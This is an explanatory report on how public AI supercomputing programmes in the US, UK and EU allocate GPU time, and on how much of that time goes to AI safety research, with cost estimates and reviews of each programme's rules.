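# Public research compute as a subsidy for AI safety work

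## What is public research compute, and in what sense is it a subsidy?

Public research compute is computing capacity that a government owns or pays for and lends to researchers, usually free of charge. AI supercomputers are the part in most demand. Each has thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), connected by links fast enough for all of them to work on one problem. Researchers use these machines to train AI models, run existing models many times, and simulate physical systems such as proteins.

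Some of those researchers work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The field includes alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards against misuse. Much of this work means training or running models, which costs money, so free machine time could amount to public support for safety. The amount of support depends on who gets the time and what they would have done without it.

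### The machines and the three programmes

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 superchips, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). Each superchip combines an H100-type GPU with a conventional processor. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a cloud vendor's price guide, puts the price of one H100 at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. At that price, the GPUs alone would cost about $136 million to $191 million. The buyer would also need servers, a network, cooling, a building with a very large power supply, and staff. A university can buy a few such servers, but it would struggle to justify buying thousands of chips that any one research group needs only occasionally. A small nonprofit could not afford them. Renting avoids the purchase, but H100 rents had risen by 40% as AI companies bid for the same chips, according to the index in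 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States is one of the three public programmes that matter most here. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and it has since supported more than 800 research projects, according to MeriTalk. Federal agencies and private companies supply the resources, and the NSF is now setting up an operations centre to turn the pilot into lasting infrastructure.

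The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of Isambard-AI and a Cambridge site. The OECD lists the Dawn machine at Cambridge, while the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists one named Zenith. The government has committed £1 billion to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030.

The EU's AI factories combine AI supercomputers with support services for companies and scientists. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body responsible for the supercomputers, does not charge for computing time. It reviews applications under separate calls for industry and science.

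### From call to award

An allocation is an award of free time on a public machine for a set period. Getting one is much like getting a research grant. For example, the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million hours of GPU time on Isambard-AI, and each project could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, first checks that applicants are eligible and their projects are in scope. The applicants then review each other's proposals. Each receives up to five from a different pool than their own, so that a harsh score cannot help the reviewer's own bid. Anyone who misses the review deadline is disqualified.

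The proposals fall into three tiers. Officials give time to the top tier first, by lottery if necessary, and then to the middle tier, again partly by lottery, until the hours run out. A successful project lead gets an offer letter and accepts the terms by logging in. In this round, the earliest start date was five weeks after the deadline. Small requests can go faster. On one light-touch route, UKRI aims to give access within two weeks and checks little more than whether the project is in scope and whether the machine "would add value" to it.

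### GPU-hours and FLOP

Most programmes award time in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, so 100 chips running for 10 hours use 1,000 GPU-hours. If every chip in Isambard-AI ran nonstop for a year, the machine would supply about 48 million GPU-hours. British start-ups alone asked for more than 67 million in three months, according to *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), an announcement from Sovereign AI, the government fund that backs such firms.

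The size of a training run has a different unit. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and the size of a run is its total FLOP. For the language models at issue here a simple rule comes close:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again, hence another 4. Running a finished model skips that second part and costs only about 2 × N per token, a useful fact for safety research, where plenty of experiments just put questions to a model that already exists. (Some models activate only a fraction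 of their parameters for each token. For those, N counts the active ones.)

Converting FLOP into GPU-hours requires the chip's peak speed P, in FLOP per second, and the fraction u of that peak that the run achieves. This fraction is always below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

GPU-hours = (6 × N × D) / (P × u × 3,600)

An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that, one GPU-hour delivers 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens takes 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 4,100 GPU-hours. With 100,000 GPU-hours, a team could train the same model on about 3.4 trillion tokens.

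All of these runs need twice the hours if the hardware operates at 20% of peak throughput instead of 40%. A group without a good engineer can therefore lose half the value of its allocation.

### What the subsidy is worth

The government provides the subsidy as computing time, usually with no money for staff. The UK government's open access call, for example, provides only compute. A university team with a postdoc already on the payroll can start at once, but a safety nonprofit with nobody free to write the code can't, however many hours it wins. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026), a pilot for small and medium-sized firms, is a partial exception because it also provides research software engineers from the publicly funded Hartree Centre to projects that need them.

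The obvious way to price an allocation is by what the same hours would cost to rent. The consultancy IntuitionLabs checked providers' own price lists in October 2026 and found H100s at $3.99 an hour from Lambda and Runpod, and at $5.97 (prepaid) or $6.88 (on demand) from Amazon. At those rates, 100,000 GPU-hours would cost $399,000, $597,000 or $688,000. The H100 is a fair comparison for Isambard-AI, which the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) says has 5,444 H100 GPUs.

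Prices vary widely, though. Spheron put H100 rents in July between $2.20 and $12.29 an hour. The median in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* was only $1.60 in November for the group of chips that includes the H100, but cheaper models in the group lower the median. About $400,000 seems a reasonable working value for 100,000 GPU-hours. A footnote in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* puts the compute budget of each fellow at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, at "12k". If that means dollars, $400,000 would cover the compute budgets of 33 fellows.

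The open access call gives no official price per GPU-hour with which to value the subsidy, although the UK's subsidy rules limit compute as a share of a firm's costs and so require someone to value it. The nearest official figure is the ceiling in the UK government's cloud pilot, which offers up to £400,000 of cloud credits per project for around 20 projects, or £8 million at most. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* gives a value of around £20 million a year for start-ups' access to AIRR as a whole.

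A rental price is also an upper estimate of what the recipient gains. A group that gets 100,000 free hours but would have paid for only 10,000 gains less than the full $399,000 rental price, because it can't sell the extra hours or use them to hire anyone.

Applicants outside academia face a further condition. Under the UK government's open access call, free compute may make up only so much of a project's eligible costs, and the organisation has to fund the remainder:

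| Type of work | Micro or small organisation | Medium-sized organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility studies and industrial research | 70% | 60% |
| Experimental development | 45% | 35% |

To receive an allocation worth £350,000, a small firm doing industrial research needs a project with at least £500,000 of eligible costs, £150,000 of it from its own funds. A medium-sized firm doing experimental development needs a £1 million project and must cover £650,000 of it. Academic organisations are exempt from the caps, but "non-academic organisations" are subject to them as well as businesses, so a safety nonprofit could have to raise matching money. Fundamental research has no cap in the call, but only research organisations may propose it.

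### A subsidy to AI research, or to safety?

The subsidy described so far is general. It lowers the cost of safety research along with every other kind of AI work, from drug discovery to chatbots, so the balance between safety and other work stays roughly the same. A targeted subsidy shifts that balance, for instance through an earmark (a share of capacity reserved in advance for one purpose) or a call for proposals on a single theme.

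Targeting can also favour goals other than safety. The open access call lists six priority areas, including fusion energy, materials science and medical research, but not safety. When Sovereign AI doubled the compute for its start-ups, the stated aim was to keep AI development in Britain.

To tell which kind of subsidy a programme provides, the natural place to start is safety's share of capacity: the GPU-hours that go to safety projects, divided by all the GPU-hours awarded. Counting projects instead would mislead, because one large training run can use more time than a hundred small studies. But the share means little alone. Five per cent would be generous if safety made up 1% of AI research and mean if it made up 10%. Dividing the one by the other gives a rough measure of tilt:

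tilt = safety's share of GPU-hours / safety's share of AI research

A value near 1 indicates a general subsidy, and a value well above 1 a subsidy that favours safety.

The best recent figures for the denominator come from conference papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. A second model's labels matched for 98% of papers on whether to keep them as safety or ethics, and for 85% of the kept papers on whether they were centrally about either. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers three machine-learning conferences and finds 8.3% for 2026, with one of the three still to come. The two figures support each other less than they seem to, because both rely on DeepSeek models and nearly the same categories, and both leave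 out the preprints, workshop papers and reports in which much safety work appears.

So a neutral programme would give safety around 6 to 8% of its GPU-hours, or roughly 510,000 to 660,000 of the 8 million in the open access call. This is only a baseline, because paper counts don't measure compute needs, and a field that mostly studies small models may need less than its share of papers implies.

Safety's measured share of AI research also depends on which papers are counted. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about one in eight. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covered a much larger body of articles from 2017 to 2022 and put safety at 2%, even though its definition included fairness and explainability.

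Definitions cause at least as much trouble. Governments often prefer the label "trustworthy AI", which also covers fairness, privacy, explainability and legal compliance. If a programme reported 10% of its GPU-hours under that label, its tilt would be 1.6 relative to Silva's 6.4%, and it would seem to favour safety. But Silva reclassified 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) had counted as safety under a definition that included robustness and verification. Only 27.3% still counted under the narrow definition, which centres on misalignment, misuse and loss of control. If the programme's hours divided the same way, 2.7% of its capacity would go to safety in the narrow sense, and the tilt would be 0.4.

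The broad count is also legitimate if it is used in both the numerator and the denominator. Safety and ethics papers together made up 12.4% of Silva's 2025 total, so 10% for trustworthy AI would be slightly below neutral. The narrow definition is also open to dispute. Silva uses it in order to criticise it, and finds that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

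Even a high tilt toward safety work might change little. If a well-funded safety lab would have rented the same chips anyway, the free hours only save its donors money. The subsidy's effect depends on additionality, the work that happens only because of the subsidy. The UK government scores applicants for cloud credits on what difference the support would make, and the open access call gives credit for opportunities that would be impossible without AIRR. But applicants know they will score better if they say their work depends on the support.

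The lotteries could provide better evidence. When officials draw lots among proposals of similar quality, winners and losers differ mainly by luck, so what the losers do without the machine is a fair guide to what the winners would have done without it. The cloud pilot's organisers already expect unsuccessful applicants to take part in its evaluation, though applicants may withdraw at any point. The organisers also have a ballot ready in case demand far exceeds supply.

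## How much of the US NAIRR pilot goes to safety research?

NAIRR began as a targeted subsidy. Bates's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* traces the idea to a letter to the research community about the urgent need for a national AI research infrastructure. In response, a 2020 law set up a task force of academic, industry and government experts, whose final report in January 2023 suggested starting with a pilot. That October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI that gave NSF 90 days to launch one. NSF launched it on 24 January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations. According to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024), the pilot would at first support research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, along with uses of AI in healthcare and in environmental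 and infrastructure sustainability.

### The first call and the first 35 awards

The first call put those purposes in order. In its instructions to applicants, the NAIRR Pilot emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and offered to consider healthcare, sustainability, education and everything else "secondarily". It gave five examples of research aims that fitted the theme:

- testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems
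- improving accuracy and reliability while controlling bias
- making models more interpretable and better at protecting privacy
- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail)
- assuring that a model "aligns with societal values and obeys safety guarantees"

The last aim is close to what safety researchers mean by alignment, and tests for dangerous capabilities would fit under the first. But NSF had targeted trustworthy AI in the broad sense, so a study of bias in a hiring tool qualified for priority as much as a study of deception in a chatbot. How much of the pilot's resources would go to safety in the narrow sense depended on who applied and which proposals the reviewers preferred.

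In May 2024 NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 awards. Twenty-seven projects received time on NSF-funded machines, such as Delta at the University of Illinois, and eight on Energy Department systems, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said at a White House event that reviewers had judged 50 projects positively but that NSF lacked the resources to support them all, MeriTalk reported.

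The announcements describe enough of these projects to try sorting them. Here, a project counts as narrow safety if its main aim is to prevent misalignment, misuse or loss of control, and as trustworthy AI only if its main aim is fairness, privacy, robustness or data security. Projects with any other main aim count as neither.

| Category | First-round projects and topics |
|---|---|
| Narrow safety | Language-model safety and security; deepfake detection |
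| Trustworthy AI only | Compressed language models; federated learning for science; privacy-preserving synthetic data; securing medical-imaging data |
| Neither | Mapping permafrost damage from satellite images; a foundation model for aquatic sciences; identifying farm pests; water flow on mountain slopes; faster scientific simulations |

Some of these classifications were close calls. Deepfake detection is a safeguard against misuse, though many people who work on it would call it media forensics. For the project on compressed language models, Vivek Srikumar's team at the University of Utah is testing ways to shrink a model until it can run on a laptop or phone, and measuring how that affects accuracy, robustness and bias. This counts as trustworthy AI under the rule above, but it could also be one of the projects officials meant by "language model safety and security". If so, the evidence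 for the narrow row is weaker than it looks.

Project titles are a poor guide to whether the work is safety research. Three of the eight Energy Department awards were for time on experimental AI chips at Argonne National Laboratory, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes each of them. One has "Reliable and Secure" in its title, but the project is to build AI models that replace the slowest parts of a scientific simulation to speed it up. Another is about federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without sharing their data. The third simulates water on 2,000 mountain slopes, and its only connection with safety is that it won time in a round on safe AI.

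By this sorting, two of the 11 entries are narrow safety and six are trustworthy AI in the broad sense. These proportions can't be applied to the whole round, because press officers chose the examples, probably for variety, and a topic such as language-model safety may cover several awards. Nine entries fall outside the narrow definition, so the number of narrow safety projects among the 35 could be from one or two to 26. The examples do show that a themed call still let in a good deal of ordinary applied science. Panchanathan presented this as a strength and praised the "unbelievable span" of the projects.

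### Counting projects and counting hours

The themed round soon became a small part of the total. The pilot had made more than 150 awards for research and teaching by about October 2024, according to Bates, and it had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026. The first 35 are less than 5% of those projects. Even if all 35 had been safety projects, that would be little evidence of where most of the capacity went.

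A programme neutral between safety and other AI research would have 51 to 66 safety projects among its 800, if the shares of conference papers (6.4% and 8.3%) are a fair baseline. But the official announcements give the number of projects and not the total hours, either overall or by topic. Two awards with published sizes each count as one project but differ fourfold in hours. Srikumar's Utah project received 20,000 hours on Delta, while David Baker received 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas to train AI on how antibodies and other proteins interact.

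Baker and Srikumar may instead have received equal allocations. Applicants for Lonestar may request node-hours, where a node is a server with several GPUs. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a set of training slides for applicants (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), includes a sample request that assumes four GPUs per node. If Baker's 5,000 hours are node-hours of that kind, he received 20,000 GPU-hours, the same as Srikumar.

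The pilot's website lists every award, with the lead researcher, affiliation, title and abstract. Under the current rules it also lists the resources each project received, so in principle someone could work out how much goes to safety research. They would have to read each abstract and apply a definition of safety, then convert every award into a common unit. The conversion is laborious because awards may be in GPU-hours, node-hours, terabytes of storage, tokens, credits or dollars, depending on the resource.

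Searching for the word "safe" isn't enough for the first step, either. One award went to a Stanford team training models that control robots. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, says researchers will want the robots to operate "safely and reliably around people". A keyword search would probably count this as safety research. But it is robotics research in which safety is a requirement, as it is in bridge-building, so under the rule used above it would go in the last row.

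### How large is the pilot?

Since the awards don't add up to a published total, the hardware offers the next best measure. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, list the chips in each federally supported machine. These are the ones with H100s or the closely related Grace Hopper chips, with the hours that each could supply if every chip ran nonstop for a year:

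| Machine | Chips | Maximum GPU-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Vista (Texas) | 608 | 5.3 million |
| DeltaAI (Illinois) | 456 | 4.0 million |
| Expanse AI (San Diego) | 136 | 1.2 million |
| Bridges-2 (Pittsburgh) | 80 | 0.7 million |
| Anvil AI (Purdue) | 80 | 0.7 million |
| Total | 1,360 | 11.9 million |

The list also includes about 900 A100s, the previous generation of Nvidia chip. A worked example in Michael and Middelkoop's slides has the H100 running roughly twice as fast, so the A100s add the equivalent of another 4 million H100-hours. Together that makes about 16 million a year, a third of what Isambard-AI alone could supply. (More than 1,200 older or smaller GPUs would add somewhat more.)

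The figure of 16 million is an upper limit, because the machines need maintenance and at least some of them also serve researchers who come through ACCESS, NSF's general programme for allocating computing time. A neutral share for safety would be at most 1.0 to 1.3 million H100-hours a year. That would support 20 to 26 projects of 50,000 hours each, which is a decent-sized research programme, although smaller than the headline figure of 800 projects might suggest.

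The Utah award is small on this scale. If all 20,000 hours were on Delta's A100s, it was worth about 10,000 H100-hours, or $40,000 at the Lambda price.

### What the companies gave, and for what

Companies also pledged resources on top of the federal machines. Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, and Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing time on its DGX platform, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for its models, restricted to research on "AI safety, evaluations, and societal impacts", and up to $250,000 more for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions.

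The $1 million is about 2% of the $51.25 million in contributions that these three companies quantified. Federal agencies were to contribute roughly as much as the private sector, according to Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*, so the restricted part is perhaps 1% of the whole pilot. Even 1% overstates the share set aside for safety research in the narrow sense, because research on societal impacts also qualified.

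A budget for model access, though small, can pay for a lot of safety work. Testing a closed model such as OpenAI's requires sending it questions through the company's servers and paying by the token, so computing time on Delta can't replace that budget. One of Michael and Middelkoop's sample requests lists OpenAI's price for GPT-4o as $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, $1 million would pay for 50 billion input tokens and 50 billion output tokens. A test of 1,000 questions, with 500 tokens in each question and 500 in each answer, would cost $10.

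OpenAI's models were also available through the pilot for work unrelated to safety. Bates describes a University of Michigan group that used them, along with Azure and Nvidia's cloud, to look for new energy-storage materials. The sample request with the GPT-4o prices, which Michael and Middelkoop rate "excellent", is for $16,000 to answer public queries on a data portal. Either OpenAI gave more than the launch figures, or the restriction was loosened.

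Anthropic, which described itself in the launch release as "an AI safety and research company", gave access to its Claude model to ten researchers who worked on climate change.

Microsoft's conditions favour science more heavily. Its page on the pilot offers the larger GPU clusters to selected projects that develop "world-class AI for science". For smaller jobs, it recommends single servers with up to four A100s or two H100s, and applicants can ask for several. Microsoft also includes tools for research on fairness, reliability and interpretability. But according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*, it later offered up to $3.5 million in Azure credits for "grand challenge" problems in science, such as drug discovery, under a new route called Deep Partnerships. That offer was three and a half times as large as OpenAI's safety credits.

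Company support is also less dependable than a public machine. Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud were all "on pause" as providers by September 2025 and still were in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic remained on the list.

### From trustworthy AI to AI for science

The theme of the first call did not last. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists cancer treatment, farming, water and power grids, manufacturing, and climate among the focus areas of a later call. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had created the pilot. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan backed a lasting operation for NAIRR. The plan also called for federal investment in interpretability, control and robustness, which are central topics in safety, but as a separate effort with no share of NAIRR's capacity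 attached.

By September 2025 the pilot had an updated list of six focus areas, which it was still using in January 2026. Safety falls under one of them, "Advancing AI methods that enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust." The other five are automation in science and engineering, research with sensitive data, combining simulations with AI, open-source tools and models, and workforce training.

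Interpretability is therefore still named, and security probably covers adversarial attacks. The line about alignment with societal values and safety guarantees is gone, as is the word "safe". A strict reader could take the "and" to mean that a project must also serve scientific discovery. That reading seems unlikely to matter much in practice, since one of the pilot's own example uses is "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust", which describes a dangerous-capability evaluation reasonably well. But an alignment project with no interpretability or security angle, unless it produces open-source tools or models, falls into the group that reviewers may consider "secondarily", as projects on permafrost and farm pests did in 2024.

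NSF's wider plans have moved the same way. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, a national effort to build an AI platform for research, and NSF has a supporting role. Ellen Zegura, the acting head of NSF's computing directorate, expects that NSF "will be priced out of" the most powerful computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She wants broad access to computing one level down, close enough to the top that researchers can test an idea there before taking it to a larger machine. This would suit safety teams that work on small or medium-sized open models, but disappoint anyone hoping that NSF will keep up with the companies.

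In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, meant to widen access to computing and data through partnerships with local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists. The stated aim is "AI-enabled scientific discovery and innovation across disciplines". Safety researchers may well get time on the hubs, but they would share them with researchers from many other disciplines.

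The NAIRR Operations Center followed a month later, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. It will run the national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, data and models, train users, and take over suitable functions from the pilot, MeriTalk reports. The centre will also collect the research community's views on how to improve the resource. This gives safety researchers a permanent office they can ask to list safety separately among the focus areas again.

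Whether NAIRR becomes permanent depends on Congress. When the pilot began, IBM had already endorsed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to authorise NAIRR. In 2026 a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced legislation to establish NAIRR formally, but the resource still had no permanent legal status in September. Passing a bill would protect the programme from a change of administration, but it would protect safety's share only if the statute set a priority or a reserve for safety. The shift from trustworthy AI to scientific discovery required only a new list of focus areas, not a new law, and a permanent NAIRR could revise its list just as easily.

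### Applying for time today

A safety team can still apply, and the eligibility rules are fairly loose. The work must have an AI component, and everyone on the project must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. Nonprofits of any size qualify on the same terms as universities, and companies may qualify for some resources. US citizenship matters only for a few machines. The team has 12 months to use its computing time, twice as long as under the first call.

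The main route takes a proposal of up to three pages at any time of year. At least two reviewers assess it against six criteria:

- fit with the focus areas
- readiness and the prospect of near-term progress
- feasibility of the technical approach
- need for the pilot's resources
- the team's knowledge and experience
- the estimate of resources and the justification for it

None of the six criteria covers how much the result would matter if the project succeeded. A reviewer who thought a certain alignment question was the most important in the field would have no obvious place to give credit for that, except under fit with the focus areas. Need for the resources is the closest to a test of additionality, but a team with a rich donor could pass it.

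After the review, a committee with a representative from every resource provider assigns the chosen projects to machines, and it may change the amount or the machine an applicant requested. The providers' involvement matters little in most fields, but safety researchers may be looking for flaws in models made by OpenAI or Anthropic, which are both providers. Applicants who request only government-funded resources can ask to have their proposals hidden from the other partners. Those who need company credits have to accept that the company may see their proposals. Applicants get a decision within three months, and access to the machine takes another one to three weeks.

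The sample requests in the slides give an idea of scale. One is for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on Intel's Habana chips, to do 200 training runs. Its total is calculated from the time a single run took in earlier work. The GPU part alone would keep all 80 of Purdue's H100s busy for 26 days. A weaker example is for 18,000 node-hours on Lonestar6, or 72,000 GPU-hours at four GPUs per node, based on earlier experiments that took 1,000 to 2,000. This would occupy all 48 of the machine's A100s for two months. Michael and Middelkoop object that the arithmetic doesn't connect the experiments to the total.

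They also list a lack of experience at a similar scale among the common weaknesses of proposals, which is likely to hurt small safety nonprofits more than established university labs. A group can address this with a start-up allocation, a capped amount of time on one resource for up to three months. The application is an online form and an optional single page, and the answer comes within two weeks. The group can use the allocation to measure how long one run takes, then put that number in a full proposal.

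Project results must also be published openly, which suits most alignment and interpretability research. The requirement is awkward for a team testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because a responsible team would withhold some of its results.

### Studying a model's internals remotely

Some safety experiments fit badly into any system of allocations. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a large open-weight model (one that anyone can download) represents the difference between true and false statements. She needs to run a few thousand sentences through it and record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. This takes little computation. For a model with 405 billion parameters, a million tokens take 2 × 405 billion × 1 million, or 8.1 × 10^17 FLOP. That is about half a GPU-hour at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, and perhaps a few GPU-hours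 at the lower efficiency common in this kind of work.

At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the researcher needs at least 11 H100s to load it, which in practice means two servers of eight. She would have to write a proposal, wait for a decision, and set up the model across both servers to do a few hours of computing.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an NSF-funded service led by Northeastern University, gets round this by keeping large open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs at the Illinois centre that runs Delta. The researcher writes her experiment on a laptop with NNsight, a free programming library. Her code marks the points in the model where she wants to read or change the activations. NNsight sends these instructions to the server, which runs the model, carries them out at the marked points, and returns only the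 values she asked to keep.

In the example of true and false statements, she might first save the activations at one layer for both kinds of sentence. Subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones gives a direction in the model's internal space. In a second experiment, the server adds that direction to the activations while the model answers a question. If the model now labels false statements as true, the direction plays some part in how it classifies them. If nothing changes, the direction may be a by-product that doesn't affect the model's answers. An ordinary chatbot service can't support this experiment because it returns only text, not activations.

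Many researchers can share one loaded model in this way, each using it for seconds at a time. This is most useful to interpretability groups at universities, which seldom have 11 H100s available. They depend on the operators' choice of which models to keep loaded, and closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude are unavailable because their owners don't release the parameters. Within those limits, NDIF is probably the best-targeted safety subsidy that NSF provides. It exists to let people study how models work inside, so nearly all of its use counts towards interpretability, whatever NAIRR's focus areas are that year.

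## How do safety researchers get time on the UK's AI supercomputers?

Isambard-AI alone could supply about three times as many GPU-hours a year as the federal machines in the NAIRR pilot, so even a small percentage of it would be a lot of compute for AI safety research. Researchers can get time on it in two main ways. They can apply to an open call, where they compete with people who work on proteins or fusion reactors, or they can work for or with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has its own access to the machine.

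UKRI publishes rules and budgets for the open calls, which hardly mention safety. Nearly all of AISI's supercomputer time should go to safety work, but the government hasn't published how much time AISI gets.

### Five open routes

UKRI has offered five routes to AIRR, which differ mostly in size:

| Route | Who may apply | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Total budget | Status in October 2026 |
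|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Universities, firms, other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Varies | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Varies | Open |
| Innovator | Universities, firms, other UK organisations | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 2 million | Closed January 2026 |
| AI for Science | Universities, firms, other UK organisations | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | 8 million | Closed December 2025 |
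| AI Open Access | Universities, firms, other UK organisations | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 8 million | Closed July 2026 |

Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists Gateway, Rapid Access and AI Open Access as the current options, but only the first two take applications year-round. Until UKRI announces another Open Access round, a safety group at a university can ask for 10,000 GPU-hours per project. That is enough to run four or five chips for three months, or all of Isambard-AI for less than two hours, and is worth about $40,000 at the Lambda price. A start-up can get twice as much through Rapid Access, but the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes that route as support for AI products that haven't yet reached the market.

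Gateway suits safety research fairly well apart from its size. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* lists sample topics that include bias, data privacy, and algorithms that resist adversarial attacks and "provide clear explanations for their decisions". Interpretability methods and defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) would fit easily. One member of staff does a light review of whether the project is in scope and does something new with AI, what it will produce, and how it supports the industrial strategy or another government priority. For the last of these, a safety team could cite the government's own institute for the subject.

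UKRI awards Gateway time every two weeks, gives priority to people new to AIRR, and expects to provide access about a month after an application. A team that has used more than 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%. Researchers may submit as many applications as they like, provided each stands alone. A lab could therefore do a fair amount of work as a series of small projects, but it couldn't split one big training run across several awards, because the parts wouldn't stand alone.

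A small award can also help a team win a larger one. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, Innovator applicants should already have used Gateway or Rapid Access. For teams that hadn't, the first month was a trial, and UKRI would hold back the full award until they had shown that their plans were feasible, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. Using that many in a month takes 14 chips running nonstop, which tests a team's engineering more than its ideas.

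### Reviewers, tiers and lotteries

Proposals to the larger calls get more than one official's review. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* promised each AI for Science proposal two independent reviewers from a panel of AI researchers, other scientists and supercomputing experts. Applicants to the Innovator and AI Open Access calls review each other's proposals.

Because applicants review each other's proposals, UKRI does not have to find hundreds of willing experts. But if a call asks for work on fusion, materials and medicine, few applicants will be safety researchers, and most reviewers of a safety proposal will probably know little about the field. They may underrate it because they miss why its question matters, or overrate an idea that a specialist would call routine.

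Each proposal then falls into one of three tiers according to its scores. Each pool of reviewers has its own share of the budget, so a project's chances depend partly on which other projects are in its pool. Suppose a pool has 2 million GPU-hours and its top-tier projects ask for 1.4 million in total. They all get their time, which leaves 600,000 for the middle tier. If ten middle-tier projects have each asked for 200,000, officials draw three at random, so each has a 30% chance. Bottom-tier projects get no time. If the top-tier projects had asked for more than 2 million, they would have gone into a lottery themselves and the middle tier would have got nothing.

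Under this system, a small difference in score matters only if it moves a project into a different tier. If reviewers admire a safety project but consider it slightly off topic, and this drops it from the top tier to the middle, its expected award in this example falls by 70%.

AI Open Access has a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. One safety project awarded the maximum of 1.4 million GPU-hours would use 17.5% of the budget, at least twice the share a neutral programme would give to all safety research. A single decision could therefore determine whether the round appears to favour safety research.

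In all three of the larger calls, UKRI and the government department responsible for science also reserve the right to pause a user's access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They promise to give as much notice as possible and to help reschedule the work. A team can limit the damage to a long training run by saving its model regularly. A pause would be worse for a team that needs results quickly, such as one testing a newly released model.

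Safety research might also gain from this rule. If someone found that a popular open-weight model could help people make a biological weapon, testing that model would presumably count as an urgent national requirement.

### Safety on the priority lists

The UK government announced the Cambridge half of AIRR in November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* listed safety first among the purposes of the two supercomputers, presenting them as a way to "discover how to make the most advanced models of AI safe". It also mentioned drug discovery and clean energy.

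AI safety was still on the list the following spring. *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, a set of slides by Williams and Alam from around April 2024 about user accounts and security, summarises a proposal from the science department for who should get time. The proposal's research examples are applied foundation models (large models adapted to a particular field), "AI safety and understanding", and large-scale AI.

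In January 2025 UKRI asked researchers whether they would like to use the machines during testing. The form, UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* (2025), gave three examples of suitable projects, one of which was "new paradigms in basic AI research such as in AI safety or novel architectures". Safety researchers could tell from this that they were welcome, but UKRI was keenest on projects that served the government's five missions, which included economic growth and clean energy.

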